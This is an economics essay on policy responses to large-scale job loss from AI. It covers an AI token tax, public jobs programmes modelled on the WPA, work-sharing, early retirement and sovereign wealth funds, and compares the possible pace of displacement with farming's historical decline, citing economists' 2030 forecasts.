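In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes a larger jobs programme, modelled on the WPA and paid for by a tax on AI companies. The tax would apply to tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use, and to the computing power behind them. Large corporate users would face a higher rate than individuals. Congress would adjust the rate so that the programme created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them.

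Casar argues that the present tax system rewards automation. An employer who replaces a worker earning $60,000 with software saves the wage and about $4,600 in payroll tax, and pays no equivalent tax on the software. If the proposed tax also slowed large companies' adoption of AI, he would see that as partly a benefit, because workers would have more time to adjust.

The Working Families Party, a progressive group that backs candidates mostly in Democratic primaries, has a third proposal. Its platform includes a federal programme to provide union jobs, according to NOTUS's *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program* (2026). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey support it, as does Casar. The platform gives no details of how the programme would work beyond higher taxes on the wealthy.

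### What it would cost

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment in 2030 is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent. In today's labour force, that difference would be about 14 million people. *After the Wreckage* (Tcherneva 2026), which argues for a permanent job guarantee, mentions a base wage of $20 an hour. A full-time job at that wage would cost about $76,000 a year.

| Cost of one job for a year | |
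|---|---|
| Wages, 2,080 hours at $20 | $41,600 |
| Employer's payroll tax and health insurance | $13,200 |
| Materials, supervision and administration | $21,200 |
| Total | $76,000 |

*A worked example. Health insurance is set at $10,000. The third row assumes the same ratio of other costs to wages as on WPA projects, where a month's work cost $82 and paid about $54.*

Hiring all 14 million would then cost about $1.06 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of today's GDP of roughly $31 trillion. That share is close to the WPA's at its peak. In the scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger, so the share would fall to about 2.6 percent. The government would get back about $9,000 per job in payroll and income tax, and would save on unemployment benefits.

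The largest uncertainty is how many other people would apply. Tens of millions of Americans earn less than $20 an hour, often without health insurance, and many would prefer the public job. Every ten million who switched would add about 2.5 percent of GDP to the program's cost, though employers could raise pay to keep them. Tcherneva wants employers to face that pressure, and gives the example of an Uber driver who could leave for regular hours and benefits at a public meal-delivery service.

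In rural India, pressure from the job guarantee raised both wages and private employment. American employers could instead buy machines, since higher pay can make a machine worth buying that was too expensive before, as it did with the power loom. The more tasks machines could do, the more people a generous guarantee would permanently draw out of private work.

If AI instead eliminated four fifths of cognitive jobs and the government hired all 82 million people who had held them, the same cost per job would bring the total to about $6.2 trillion a year, or 20 percent of today's GDP. Americans have devoted more than twice that share to a public purpose, but only for a few years during a world war.

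### Who would pay, and for how long

Most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, and most of that comes from wages. In the extreme scenario, total wages would stay about the same, and so would this revenue, while capital owners' income would rise by about a third of today's GDP. A 10% tax on that increase would pay for the 14 million jobs.

Collecting it would be harder than this arithmetic suggests. Companies can book profits in countries with low taxes, and shareholders pay no tax on gains until they sell. A tax on AI use would avoid both problems, since computers in a data centre are easier to find than profits. But a firm running a freely downloadable model on its own servers would buy no tokens, so the tax would also have to cover its computing power. Firms could also rent computing power abroad.

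Casar's model for an adjustable rate is the Universal Service Fund, which telephone companies pay into and which subsidises service for poor households and remote areas. Its rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025, mainly because the long-distance revenue it applies to shrank. AI use is growing, so the base for Casar's rate would expand at first. But as programs got more efficient, the same work would need less computing, and Congress would have to keep raising the rate to bring in the same money.

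Voters might support such a tax if unemployment reached 12 percent, as they supported Roosevelt. Tcherneva accepts that a job guarantee is a political nonstarter under present conditions, and NOTUS reports that an earlier wave of interest among Democrats faded partly because of the cost. Support can also disappear once most people have work again, which is why Roosevelt closed the WPA in 1943. If AI made the unemployment permanent, the programme would have to be permanent too. A majority would have to keep voting for it against owners who were getting richer and could spend more on elections.

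A government that employed many millions of people who had nowhere else to work would have power over them. Neumann and colleagues found that relief spending rose more in election years than local conditions explained, and tended to climb in the months before the vote. Congress barred Communists from WPA jobs. A legal right to a job, enforceable in court, would protect workers better than a programme that officials could expand or cut at will.

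### Objections: make-work and the simplicity of cash

Critics of the WPA called its work "leaf raking" and "shovel leaning". The Congressional Research Service traces much of this criticism to the WPA's rules, which barred it from building anything that might take business from private contractors and from selling goods and services that private firms sold. Those limits ruled out many of the most useful jobs. The 2026 bills contain a weaker version of this rule, which bars participants from doing work that existing employees would otherwise do. It would protect those employees but also push the new programme towards work that nobody had been willing to pay for.

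Tcherneva replies that much of this work is valuable. Schools need aides, old people need help at home, and public agencies are short of staff. She notes that 350 federal investigators oversee the safety of about 500,000 trucking companies. She concedes that similar programmes abroad had flaws, but says they improved participants' lives and blames the flaws on governments that underfunded the programmes and meant them to be temporary.

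Workers' previous occupations would matter more to a public jobs programme after an AI shock than they did in the 1930s. More than half of the unemployed then were labourers and semi-skilled workers, who could start on a road crew at once. The WPA struggled to find projects for clerks and professionals, largely because towns proposed too few. After an AI shock, most of the unemployed would be clerks and professionals, and AI is already good at the surveys and record-sorting that the WPA gave to clerks. Paying people to do those tasks would be the kind of make-work, or "leaf raking", that critics accused the WPA of funding.

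If AI replaced only cognitive work, the useful public jobs would be mostly in person, such as looking after children, visiting old people, repairing schools or clearing brush that feeds wildfires. Private employers would be short of workers for similar jobs, and secure public jobs could keep people from filling them, as the WPA seems to have done in Cleveland. The programme would do less harm if it served as training. A former accountant could earn a public wage while she learned to install insulation or care for frail patients, and then take a private job. The eight weeks of paid training in the bills would be enough for some of these jobs but not for a skilled trade.

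Organising the work would take officials and foremen. The Civil Works Administration, a predecessor of the WPA, started in November 1933 and employed up to four million people that winter, so a programme can grow quickly. But its accident rate was high, and the WPA's final report attributes much of the confusion and waste in the early programmes to a lack of prepared plans. It recommended designing and funding projects before the next slump, which would cost little to do now whether or not AI causes one.

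Sending people money is also hard to administer, though it would avoid most of these problems because recipients need no supervision. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, weekly claims for unemployment benefit rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, and nearly every state's computer system crashed, according to Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*. Criminal gangs then flooded the new programmes with false claims, and states later demanded money back from people they had paid correctly. Evermore, who works for a group that campaigns for workers' rights, wants Congress to repair the system before the next crisis. A jobs programme would need the same checks on entitlement, plus a payroll, worksites and insurance.

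So the case for jobs over cash has to rest on what people get from working. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had little opportunity to work. One group received a weekly payment for recording their neighbours' daily activities, another received the same amount without working, and a third received almost no money. The workers became noticeably less depressed and more satisfied with their lives, but the people given only cash did not. Two thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

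The refugees had been idle for a long time, and an office worker with friends and hobbies might miss a job less. The refugees also knew that the researchers wanted their notes. If AI and robots could do everything, most public jobs would exist for the sake of the people doing them, and everyone would know it. Visiting a lonely neighbour or coaching a children's football team might still feel like real work, because the neighbour or the children would notice if nobody came. Checking forms that software had already checked probably would not, and the worker might reasonably prefer to get the money without the job.

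## Shorter hours, earlier retirement and leaving the labour force

People can also adjust to machines by doing less paid work over their lives. Full-time production workers in fourteen industrial countries averaged 64 hours a week in 1870, according to *The times they are not changin’* (Huberman and Minns, 2007). By 2000 men averaged 40 hours and women 36, and workers had 33 days of holiday a year, up from 14.

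| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1938 | 1950 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 39.1 |
| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 40.7 |
| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 41.6 |
| Average of countries | 64.3 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 40.1 |

*Weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming, from Huberman and Minns. The average covers up to fourteen countries.*

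Annual working hours fell by nearly half between 1870 and 2000, from 3,131 to 1,627. This slightly overstates the fall because the figures from 1950 onwards include part-time workers and the earlier ones do not.

Huberman and Minns cite an estimate by the economic historian Robert Fogel that an American starting work could expect about 40 years in the labour force in both 1880 and 1995, because longer lives made up for later starts and earlier retirement. Annual hours fell, so 40 years of work came to about 122,000 hours in 1880 and 74,000 in the 1990s.

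### Why people work less when they earn more

Suppose a mechanic works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, earning $800, and her pay then rises to $30 an hour. She could now earn $800 in under 27 hours, and because the raise makes her richer, she can afford more free time. Economists call this the income effect. But an hour off now costs her $30 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. If the income effect is slightly stronger, she might work 37 hours for $1,110, taking most of the gain as money and some as time.

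Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, think this describes the last 150 years. Hours worked per person fell by a little under half a percent a year across 25 countries. They worked out which preferences would lead people to choose a steady fall in hours while productivity and consumption grew steadily. If productivity rises by a factor *g*, the answer is

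*hours change by a factor g^(−ν), and consumption by a factor g^(1−ν)*

where ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. At ν = 0 the two cancel and hours never change, which is the usual assumption in economic models. Productivity growth of 2 percent a year and a 0.4 percent fall in hours imply a ν of about 0.2. Each doubling of productivity then cuts hours by 13 percent and raises consumption by 74 percent.

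Keynes expected people to take far more of the gains from productivity as free time than they have. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. People would still want some work, so they would share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He was about right on income, as British income per head is now roughly five times its 1930 level. But Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports an average week of 35.9 hours, one hour less than in 2015. At that pace a fifteen-hour week is two centuries away. If hours fall by 0.2% for each 1% rise in productivity (ν = 0.2), productivity would have to rise about 300-fold to bring the British week down from the 47 hours of 1929 to 15.

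Keynes misjudged how much people would want. He thought growth would soon satisfy the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, though he admitted that the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. People have kept buying more to satisfy both.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, reject the explanation that people work less because they are richer. In labour surveys from 160 countries, they found that people aged 20 to 59 do not tend to work less as countries get richer. Americans of that age, including those without jobs, average about 30 hours of work a week, as they did in 1900, because women took up paid work while men's hours fell. The young and the old do work less in rich countries, but national income no longer predicts their hours once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions.

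The disagreement is partly about what to count. Hours per worker fell, as Boppart and Krusell's theory predicts, and the surveys leave out the housework that women did before they took paid jobs. But Gethin and Saez are right that income alone does little to determine working hours. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, 2025) date most of the worldwide fall to between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing, and argue that people who wanted more leisure had to organise and change the law to get it. The largest drop in the table, between 1913 and 1929, followed the campaigns for an eight-hour day after the First World War.

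### How retirement spread

The share of American men aged 65 and over in the labour force fell from 78 percent in 1880 to 43.5 percent in 1940 and 17.5 percent in 2000, according to Short's *Economic History of Retirement in the United States*. About half of the fall came before Social Security paid its first regular benefits in 1940. Short credits rising income, including income from older pensions. In 1900 about a fifth of white men aged 55 and over drew a pension for serving in the Union Army during the Civil War. The pension replaced about 30 percent of a labourer's income on average, and the economist Dora Costa found that it made veterans much more likely to retire.

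Looking only at when Social Security started misses Old Age Assistance, which Congress created in 1935 to help states pay poor people over 65. By 1940 it reached 22 percent of people that age, and some states paid far more than others. *Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply* (Fetter and Lockwood, 2018) compares men in more and less generous states. Up to the age of 65, they were equally likely to be in the labour force, but after 65 they dropped out faster in the generous states. Fetter and Lockwood estimate that the programme cut participation among men aged 65 to 74 by 8.5 percentage points, more than half of the fall in the 1930s.

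Nearly half of that reduction came from men who had been unemployed or on work relief. If nobody would hire a man of 66, the payment gave him an income and a reason to stop looking for work.

Employers used pensions in a similar way. The Pennsylvania Railroad paid for its workers' pensions and made them retire at 70, and firms saw such schemes as a humane way to remove older, less productive staff. Retirement could therefore amount to dismissal for some workers, even if it was a reward for others.

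### Early exits from steel towns and coalfields

European governments deliberately used early retirement when heavy industry shrank. The French steel industry was collapsing by the end of the 1970s, and lowering the retirement age did not remove enough jobs, so workers had to retire at 50, according to École de Paris du management's *What should be done with the old employees of Usinor* (2000). It describes entire regions as socially devastated. Luxembourg's steelmaker still offered retirement at 57 in 2001 under arrangements that began in the 1977 crisis, Eurofound's *Agreement on early retirement in iron and steel* (2001) reports. In Belgium, about 120,000 people in a workforce of four million were on early retirement allowances at the peak, according to Belga's *After 50 years Belgium doesn’t want to get rid of older workers*.

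Early retirement was expensive for companies and the state. Firms often chose it anyway because it avoided conflict with their workers, according to the European handbook *Socially responsible restructuring*. A steelworker of 55 had little chance of finding a comparable job, and his union would accept a pension more readily than a layoff.

Politicians also hoped that each early retirement would open a job for a young person. Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2009), in *Social Security Programs and Retirement Around the World*, summarised studies of rich countries and found no evidence that it did. Where benefits drew more older people out of work, youth unemployment was if anything higher. The taxes that fund the pensions make hiring more expensive.

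*A Clash of Generations*, a study of an Italian reform that suddenly raised the retirement age, points the other way. Firms that had to keep more older workers hired fewer young ones. Both results can be true, because one concerns whole economies over decades and the other individual firms during a slump. Even in Italy, though, keeping five older workers for a year meant only about one fewer full-time job for young workers. A firm replacing clerks with software would probably refill even fewer of the jobs its retiring clerks left.

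Disability benefits also moved displaced workers out of the labour force, though less openly. In Britain the number of working-age people on sickness and disability benefits more than tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, to about 2.5 million. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill found that recorded unemployment in the coalfields hardly rose as the pits closed in the 1980s, because many of the men who lost their jobs left the labour force, often as permanently sick. In the Netherlands nearly a million of the country's 15 million people were on disability benefits by 1990. Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders showed that disability payments in American coal counties rose when the coal industry did badly and fell when it boomed, a pattern that changes in miners' health can't explain. David Autor and Mark Duggan estimated that growth in the disability rolls had lowered the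 measured US unemployment rate by about half a percentage point since 1984.

Most of these people claimed honestly. A miner with damaged lungs and a bad back could keep a light job at a pit that had employed him for thirty years, but once he lost that job no new employer would take him, so the same illness now kept him out of work. Disability benefits were paid for being unable to work, so looking for a job put them at risk, and few people who went onto them returned to work.

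Governments have since been trying to reverse this. Belgium now has only about 10,000 people in early retirement and is closing the scheme because companies are short of staff. American men were more likely to be in the labour force in 2024 than in 1994 at almost every age from 50 to 80, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Will the Average Retirement Age Keep Rising?*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in 2025 that a four-day week would not preserve Germany's prosperity (Fortune, 2025).

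They could reverse again if AI ended the shortage of office staff. About 38 million Americans aged 55 or over have jobs. If 62 percent of them do cognitive work, as in the workforce as a whole, retiring all of those cognitive workers would remove about 24 million people from the workforce. That is nearly half the number who would be displaced if half of today's cognitive jobs disappeared. Paying each retiree $30,000 a year would cost about 2.3 percent of GDP. The scheme would also retire many nurses and teachers who are still needed, so in practice it would have to be limited to certain occupations.

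### Work-sharing

A government can shorten everyone's working week instead of having some people leave work permanently. During the Depression, most large US employers signed a 1933 agreement with President Roosevelt to cut hours and raise hourly pay. The economist Jason Taylor estimates that the agreement created more than a million jobs within months. The average week had fallen to 37.3 hours by 1938, but it was back to 42.4 in 1950, when work was plentiful. Americans had accepted the shorter week because work was scarce, and many would have preferred longer hours.

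France's 35-hour week is the best-known modern test. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 cut the standard week from 39 hours, first in firms with more than 20 employees and later in smaller ones. Most workers kept their monthly pay, so their hourly pay rose by about 11 percent, and the government lowered payroll taxes to compensate employers.

Government statisticians credited France's 35-hour week with about 350,000 jobs, but the accompanying tax cuts and a strong economy could have produced many of those. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared the rest of France with Alsace and Moselle, where employers could count two extra local holidays towards the reduction and so cut hours by less. They found that employment did no better where hours fell more. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large firms with small ones and also found no overall gain, although more people took second jobs. Bruno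 Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that after France cut the week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than people already on shorter weeks. Jennifer Hunt found no clear gain in jobs from the shorter weeks that German unions won after 1985.

The reason is mostly cost. An American employer who replaces one person on $60,000 with two half-timers on $30,000 each has to buy two health insurance policies instead of one. At $10,000 a policy, the same work costs $80,000 instead of $70,000, before any extra training. If the half-timers also expect the old monthly pay, the employer has more reason to buy software instead.

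Sharing work is more effective as a temporary measure, because it depends on the work coming back. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, firms cut hours in a slump and the state replaces part of the lost pay. The scheme covered about six million workers in April 2020, and most went back to full hours.

If AI took over half of cognitive work, dividing the rest equally would leave each office worker about 20 hours a week. A lawyer might manage on half pay, but a receptionist earning $22 an hour would make less than $23,000 a year and would need a second job or transfer payments. Sharing hours would not be possible if machines did all the work.

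### If hourly pay stops rising

The mechanic took shorter hours because each hour paid more. Between 1985 and 2016, annual hours per worker fell from 1,666 to 1,396 in Germany but only from 1,882 to 1,822 in the United States, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes the end of falling hours in the 1980s to the well-off taking most of the gains from productivity. This explanation fits the United States better than Germany, where inequality also grew but hours kept falling and part-time work spread. Huberman and Minns found a similar link before 1900, when unequal pay went with longer hours in America, Canada and Australia.

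In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay is 34 percent higher for builders and carers and 11.5 percent lower for office workers. With a ν of 0.2, the income effect would eventually make builders and carers want to work about 6 percent less, although employers would be short of them. Office workers would want to work slightly more. This is a long-run relationship, and people may not change their hours that much in four years, but it gives no reason to expect a voluntary fall in hours where there is too little work.

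Income from something other than wages would have a clearer effect, because it makes people richer without raising the wage they give up by taking an hour off. Swedish lottery winners earned roughly $1,100 a year less for every $100,000 they won. In a study of low-income Americans that ended in 2023, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than those who received $50 a month. Payments of that size would not lead most people to leave their jobs, and they would not be enough to support someone who had lost one.

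Pensions are the most familiar non-wage income, but they are funded from wages. American workers and employers together pay 12.4 percent of wages, up to a ceiling, into Social Security. In the extreme scenario, this revenue would not grow with the economy, and every early retirement would add to pension spending. A government that wanted to retire millions of people at 55 would have to tax something other than wages.

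### The 2026 proposals for income without wages

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in which the policy response depends on the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent unemployment, Americans would receive capital accounts, investment funds in their own names that are partly invested in shares of AI companies. The government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5 percent annual return, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, so Anthropic is right to warn that such accounts cannot make up for a permanent job loss soon.

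For unemployment of about 10 percent, Anthropic proposes unemployment insurance that automatically lasts longer, and monthly payments for people who have used theirs up or never found a first job. If unemployment rose above the highest level on record, benefits would move towards one common level instead of being a share of each person's old wage. For that case Anthropic only lists possible measures, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions), public funds that own part of the AI industry, and taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use. The company says it would pay its fair share. It has an obvious interest in which of these taxes Congress chooses.

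Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares, according to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026). A public fund would hold and vote the shares, sit on the companies' boards and eventually pay dividends to the public. President Trump has also shown interest in government stakes in AI firms, but David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation. A government that owned half of an industry would also have a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

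If the companies that paid the tax were worth $4 trillion in total, the fund would hold $2 trillion. Paying out 4 percent of it a year would give each of about 270 million adults roughly $300 a year. A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than a tenth of GDP, and would need a fund of about $81 trillion at the same payout rate. Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, but it belongs to fewer than six million people.

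So a fund set up now could pay people enough to live on only if AI companies became many times more valuable. That may happen when people need the money, since shares in the companies that replaced workers would rise as wages fell. This insurance is a better reason to start early than the size of the first dividends. But a fund that held only AI companies would miss any gains that went to chip makers, landowners or ordinary firms that used cheap AI.

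### Living without a job

Keynes looked forward to abundance "with dread", and asked whether ordinary people deprived of their tasks would suffer a general nervous breakdown. Later research distinguishes between a displaced worker's loss of income and the loss of the place in society that came with the job.

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men for several years in the 1980s and found that unemployment lowered their satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb then studied Germans who moved from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their income and their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to work, and they became markedly more satisfied. In an earlier study, Knabe, Schöb and others asked several hundred Germans how they had felt during the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied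 with their lives, but they had enjoyed their days about as much as people with jobs, because they spent fewer hours on things they disliked.

This is encouraging, because a society can give people the status of retirees by changing a rule. That status may also be easier to gain when many people need it. Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British people less where more of those around them were also unemployed.

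But early retirement can also do harm. From 1988, Austria let older workers in its steel regions draw unemployment benefit for about four years, which many used as a bridge to retirement. Andreas Kuhn, Stefan Staubli and colleagues compared them with similar workers elsewhere and found that each year of earlier retirement raised blue-collar men's risk of dying early by about 7 percent. Women's risk did not change. Lost income is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the men still had an income, but the researchers could not directly observe how they spent their days. By contrast, Swedish lottery winners, who chose how much to work and mostly kept their jobs, were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade after a large prize.

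These studies all describe people in a society where most adults work. If AI replaced only cognitive work, a 58-year-old accountant who retired early would fit an existing role, but a 35-year-old who stopped working would not, especially while builders were short of workers and paying taxes to support her. If machines could do all work, nobody would resent her for not taking a job, and people of any age might gain the status that retirees have now. But the retirees in these studies had already had careers. No one has yet measured how people fare when they have a good income and plenty of company but grew up with no expectation that anyone would need their work.

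## How fast workers moved in the past, and how fast AI might require it

Farming shows how quickly a very large occupation can shrink while most people still find work. Its share of the American workforce was 41 percent in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 1.9 percent in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). The share had already fallen from 69 percent in 1840, according to the National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995). It fell fastest between 1900 and 1930, by about 0.65 percentage points a year.

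In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, about 13% of the labour force leaves cognitive jobs between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is 3.7 percentage points a year, nearly six times the fastest pace at which workers left farming. In today's labour force of about 170 million, it would mean about 22 million people in three and a half years, compared with the 5.8 million jobs American factories lost in the decade after 2000.

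| | Share of workers, start and end (%) | Fall in points a year | Fall as a percentage of the share, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, 1840–1890 | 69 to 43 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Farming, 1900–1930 | 41 to 21.5 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| Farming, 1930–1945 | 21.5 to 16 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Farming, 1945–1970 | 16 to 4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Cognitive jobs, substantial scenario, 2026–2030 | 60 to 57.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Cognitive jobs, extreme scenario, 2026–2030 | 60 to 47 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

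*Calculated from figures in National Research Council (first row), Dimitri and colleagues (other farming rows) and Korinek and colleagues.*

The last column matters because an occupation can shrink as its workers retire. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year. An occupation that shrinks more slowly than that can do so without anyone losing a job, provided enough young people choose other work. Farm employment shrank more slowly than that until the Second World War. Between 1945 and 1970 it shrank more than twice as fast as people retire, so many workers, including the cotton pickers, had to leave in mid-career.

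Cognitive jobs in the extreme scenario shrink faster still. Even if employers hired no young people for this work, retirement would account for only about two fifths of the fall, and the rest would have to come from workers who are years from retirement. In the substantial scenario, retirement could account for the whole fall, so established workers might barely notice it while graduates found fewer openings.

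The dispute over how fast AI will spread therefore matters for who gets hurt. In Tawil's Carnegie Endowment survey, the alarmed camp expects AI to substitute for a large part of office work over roughly a decade, while the patient camp expects this to take several decades or longer. If half of cognitive jobs disappeared in ten years, the share of workers in those jobs would fall by three percentage points a year. Over forty years, the same loss would be 0.75 points a year, close to the rate at which farming's share of workers fell from 1900 to 1930.

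### Why the comparison with farming is imperfect

The farm figures are historical, but the extreme scenario rests on assumptions, including Korinek and colleagues' assumption that AI goes from doing or helping with about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 to 30 percent by 2030. Past technologies spread much more slowly. In 1930, after more than a decade of mass production, there was only about one tractor for every seven American farms, and in 1945 there were two for every five. Installing software is easier than buying a tractor, but firms still have to reorganise their work around it. If the extreme scenario's job losses took ten years instead of three and a half, the pace would still be twice that of the fastest job losses in farming.

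A sector's share of the workforce can also fall without people losing their work. Effland and Dimitri (2005), in *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy*, count 5.7 million American farms in 1900 and 6.3 million in 1930. Farming's share of the workforce halved in those years largely because the rest of the economy grew. If the labour force now grows by only a third of a percent a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume, a share can fall by several points a year only if people leave jobs they already have.

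The 13 points include people who have found no other work. Only about five of the 13 are in other work by 2030, but that is still 1.4 points a year, twice the farm record. Americans have moved faster than that once, when the government mobilised them for the Second World War.

Workers left farming as fast as other employers hired them, so tractors alone did not set the pace. Between 1930 and 1945 the number of tractors rose from 920,000 to 2.4 million, yet the share of workers in farming fell more slowly than in the previous thirty years, even though the war drew people away at the end. Off-farm jobs were scarce in the 1930s, and Dimitri and colleagues describe farm households stuck with incomes that were low even for the Depression. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, AI ends jobs faster than other employers can hire.

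### When the new work needs different skills

How fast people can move also depends on how much the new work resembles the old. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods when technology raised demand for certain occupations. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines did this for factory trades such as machinist and toolmaker. After 1980, computers and communications equipment did it for managers, scientists and instructors. The study scores each occupation by how concentrated its workers were in the industries that used the technology, then tracks men's employment in high-scoring occupations relative to others for forty years.

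Employment in the factory trades grew quickly between 1900 and 1920. Men over 30 moved into them too, and the response of younger men was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, pay in computer-heavy occupations rose within ten years, but employment in them did not outpace other occupations until after 2000, and almost all of the growth came from men under 30. The total shift over forty years was about half as large as the earlier shift into the factory trades.

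Pay rose twenty years before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted workers and could not find them. If firms had merely been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would have risen gradually together.

Adão and colleagues think the reason was how much the skills needed in growing occupations differed from those used in other work. They measured how much each occupation relied on manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The trades that grew after 1900 had much the same mix as other work of the time, while the occupations that grew after 1980 had a very different mix. That made it easier for a farmhand to learn to run a factory machine than for a machinist to learn to run a research department.

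One model explains how quickly workers move when technology changes. Each worker's skills make them more productive with one technology than with another. When a technology improves, jobs that use it pay more, and an existing worker moves if the higher pay makes up for being less good at the new job. If the jobs need similar skills, many people move and the pay gap soon closes. If the skills are very different, few people move and the gap stays wide, which encourages people who have not yet trained to train for the better-paid work. The economy then changes about as fast as one generation replaces another.

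Suppose a growing trade needs to draw 20 more people from a workforce of 100, and each year 2.5 of the 100 retire and 2.5 young people replace them. If existing workers can do the job, employers might fill the places within a year or two. If only newcomers can, filling them takes eight years even if every newcomer chooses the trade, and sixteen if half do.

The evidence has weaknesses. No one recorded the task content of jobs in 1900, so the researchers assumed that the ranking of occupations by type of task was the same then as in 1980. The wage evidence for the early period covers manufacturing as a whole, not individual occupations. Other shocks, including the First World War, also raised demand for factory workers, though the results were similar when the researchers scored occupations by their use of electricity instead. But moving was probably harder in 1900, when a factory job often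 meant leaving the countryside, and older men moved anyway.

If AI replaced only cognitive work, the growing jobs would be manual, which are about as different from office work as jobs can be. The model then implies that physical work would pay well, few middle-aged accountants would move into it, and most of the shift would come through young people. There aren't enough of them to complete it by 2030. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, or 14 million over the scenario's three and a half years, and about five million of those would be needed to replace physical workers who retire. Even if none of the 14 million took an office job, only about nine million would be left to fill the 24 million extra physical jobs that employers would offer if people could move freely.

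Young people may also hesitate to train for a trade that pays well in 2028, because in the model they choose their skills based on pay over a whole career, and robots may be able to do that work by 2040.

### What forecasters expected

Most economists do not expect anything like the extreme scenario. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three levels AI might reach by 2030. With slow progress, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it does nearly all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical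 tasks.

Economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, including the robot tests of November, so their odds of rapid progress would probably be higher now.

The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 61.5 percent with slow AI progress and 59.3 percent with rapid progress, a difference of about six million people. For 2050, HCAMag reports their forecasts as 59.2 percent with slow progress, 57.0 with moderate and 55.0 with rapid. Some of the decline would happen anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall under rapid progress, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

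These changes are small, given that the machines would outdo people at most tasks. Even with rapid progress, the economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030. That is half the rate in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though AI does no physical work in that scenario. The economists' main reason is that new technologies have always taken a long time to spread. But they are far from sure. The pooled ranges from each economist implied about a one-in-seven chance that the participation rate would be below 45 percent in 2050.

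They also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. They expected the number of keyboard clerks, other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers to shrink, and the number of carers, personal service workers, health professionals and soldiers to grow. Assuming rapid progress hardly changed the ranking. Over the longer run, they expected office jobs to hold up better than manual ones. With rapid progress, they expected business and analytical jobs to remain about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, while industrial and skilled manual jobs fall from 13 percent to 8 and care and other services grow from 46 percent to 57.

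The economists' forecast is nearly the reverse of cognitive-only substitution, partly because the rapid scenario includes capable robots. Habit may also play a part, since manual jobs have been shrinking and office jobs growing for as long as any of these economists have been alive. Their forecast depends heavily on care and services taking in workers even when robots can help in any home.

### What the data show by late 2026

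The clearest change is among young workers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford estimated a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. By August 2026, the Stanford estimate had grown to 19 percent. Karger and colleagues note that pay in the exposed jobs rose as employment fell, which would fit firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

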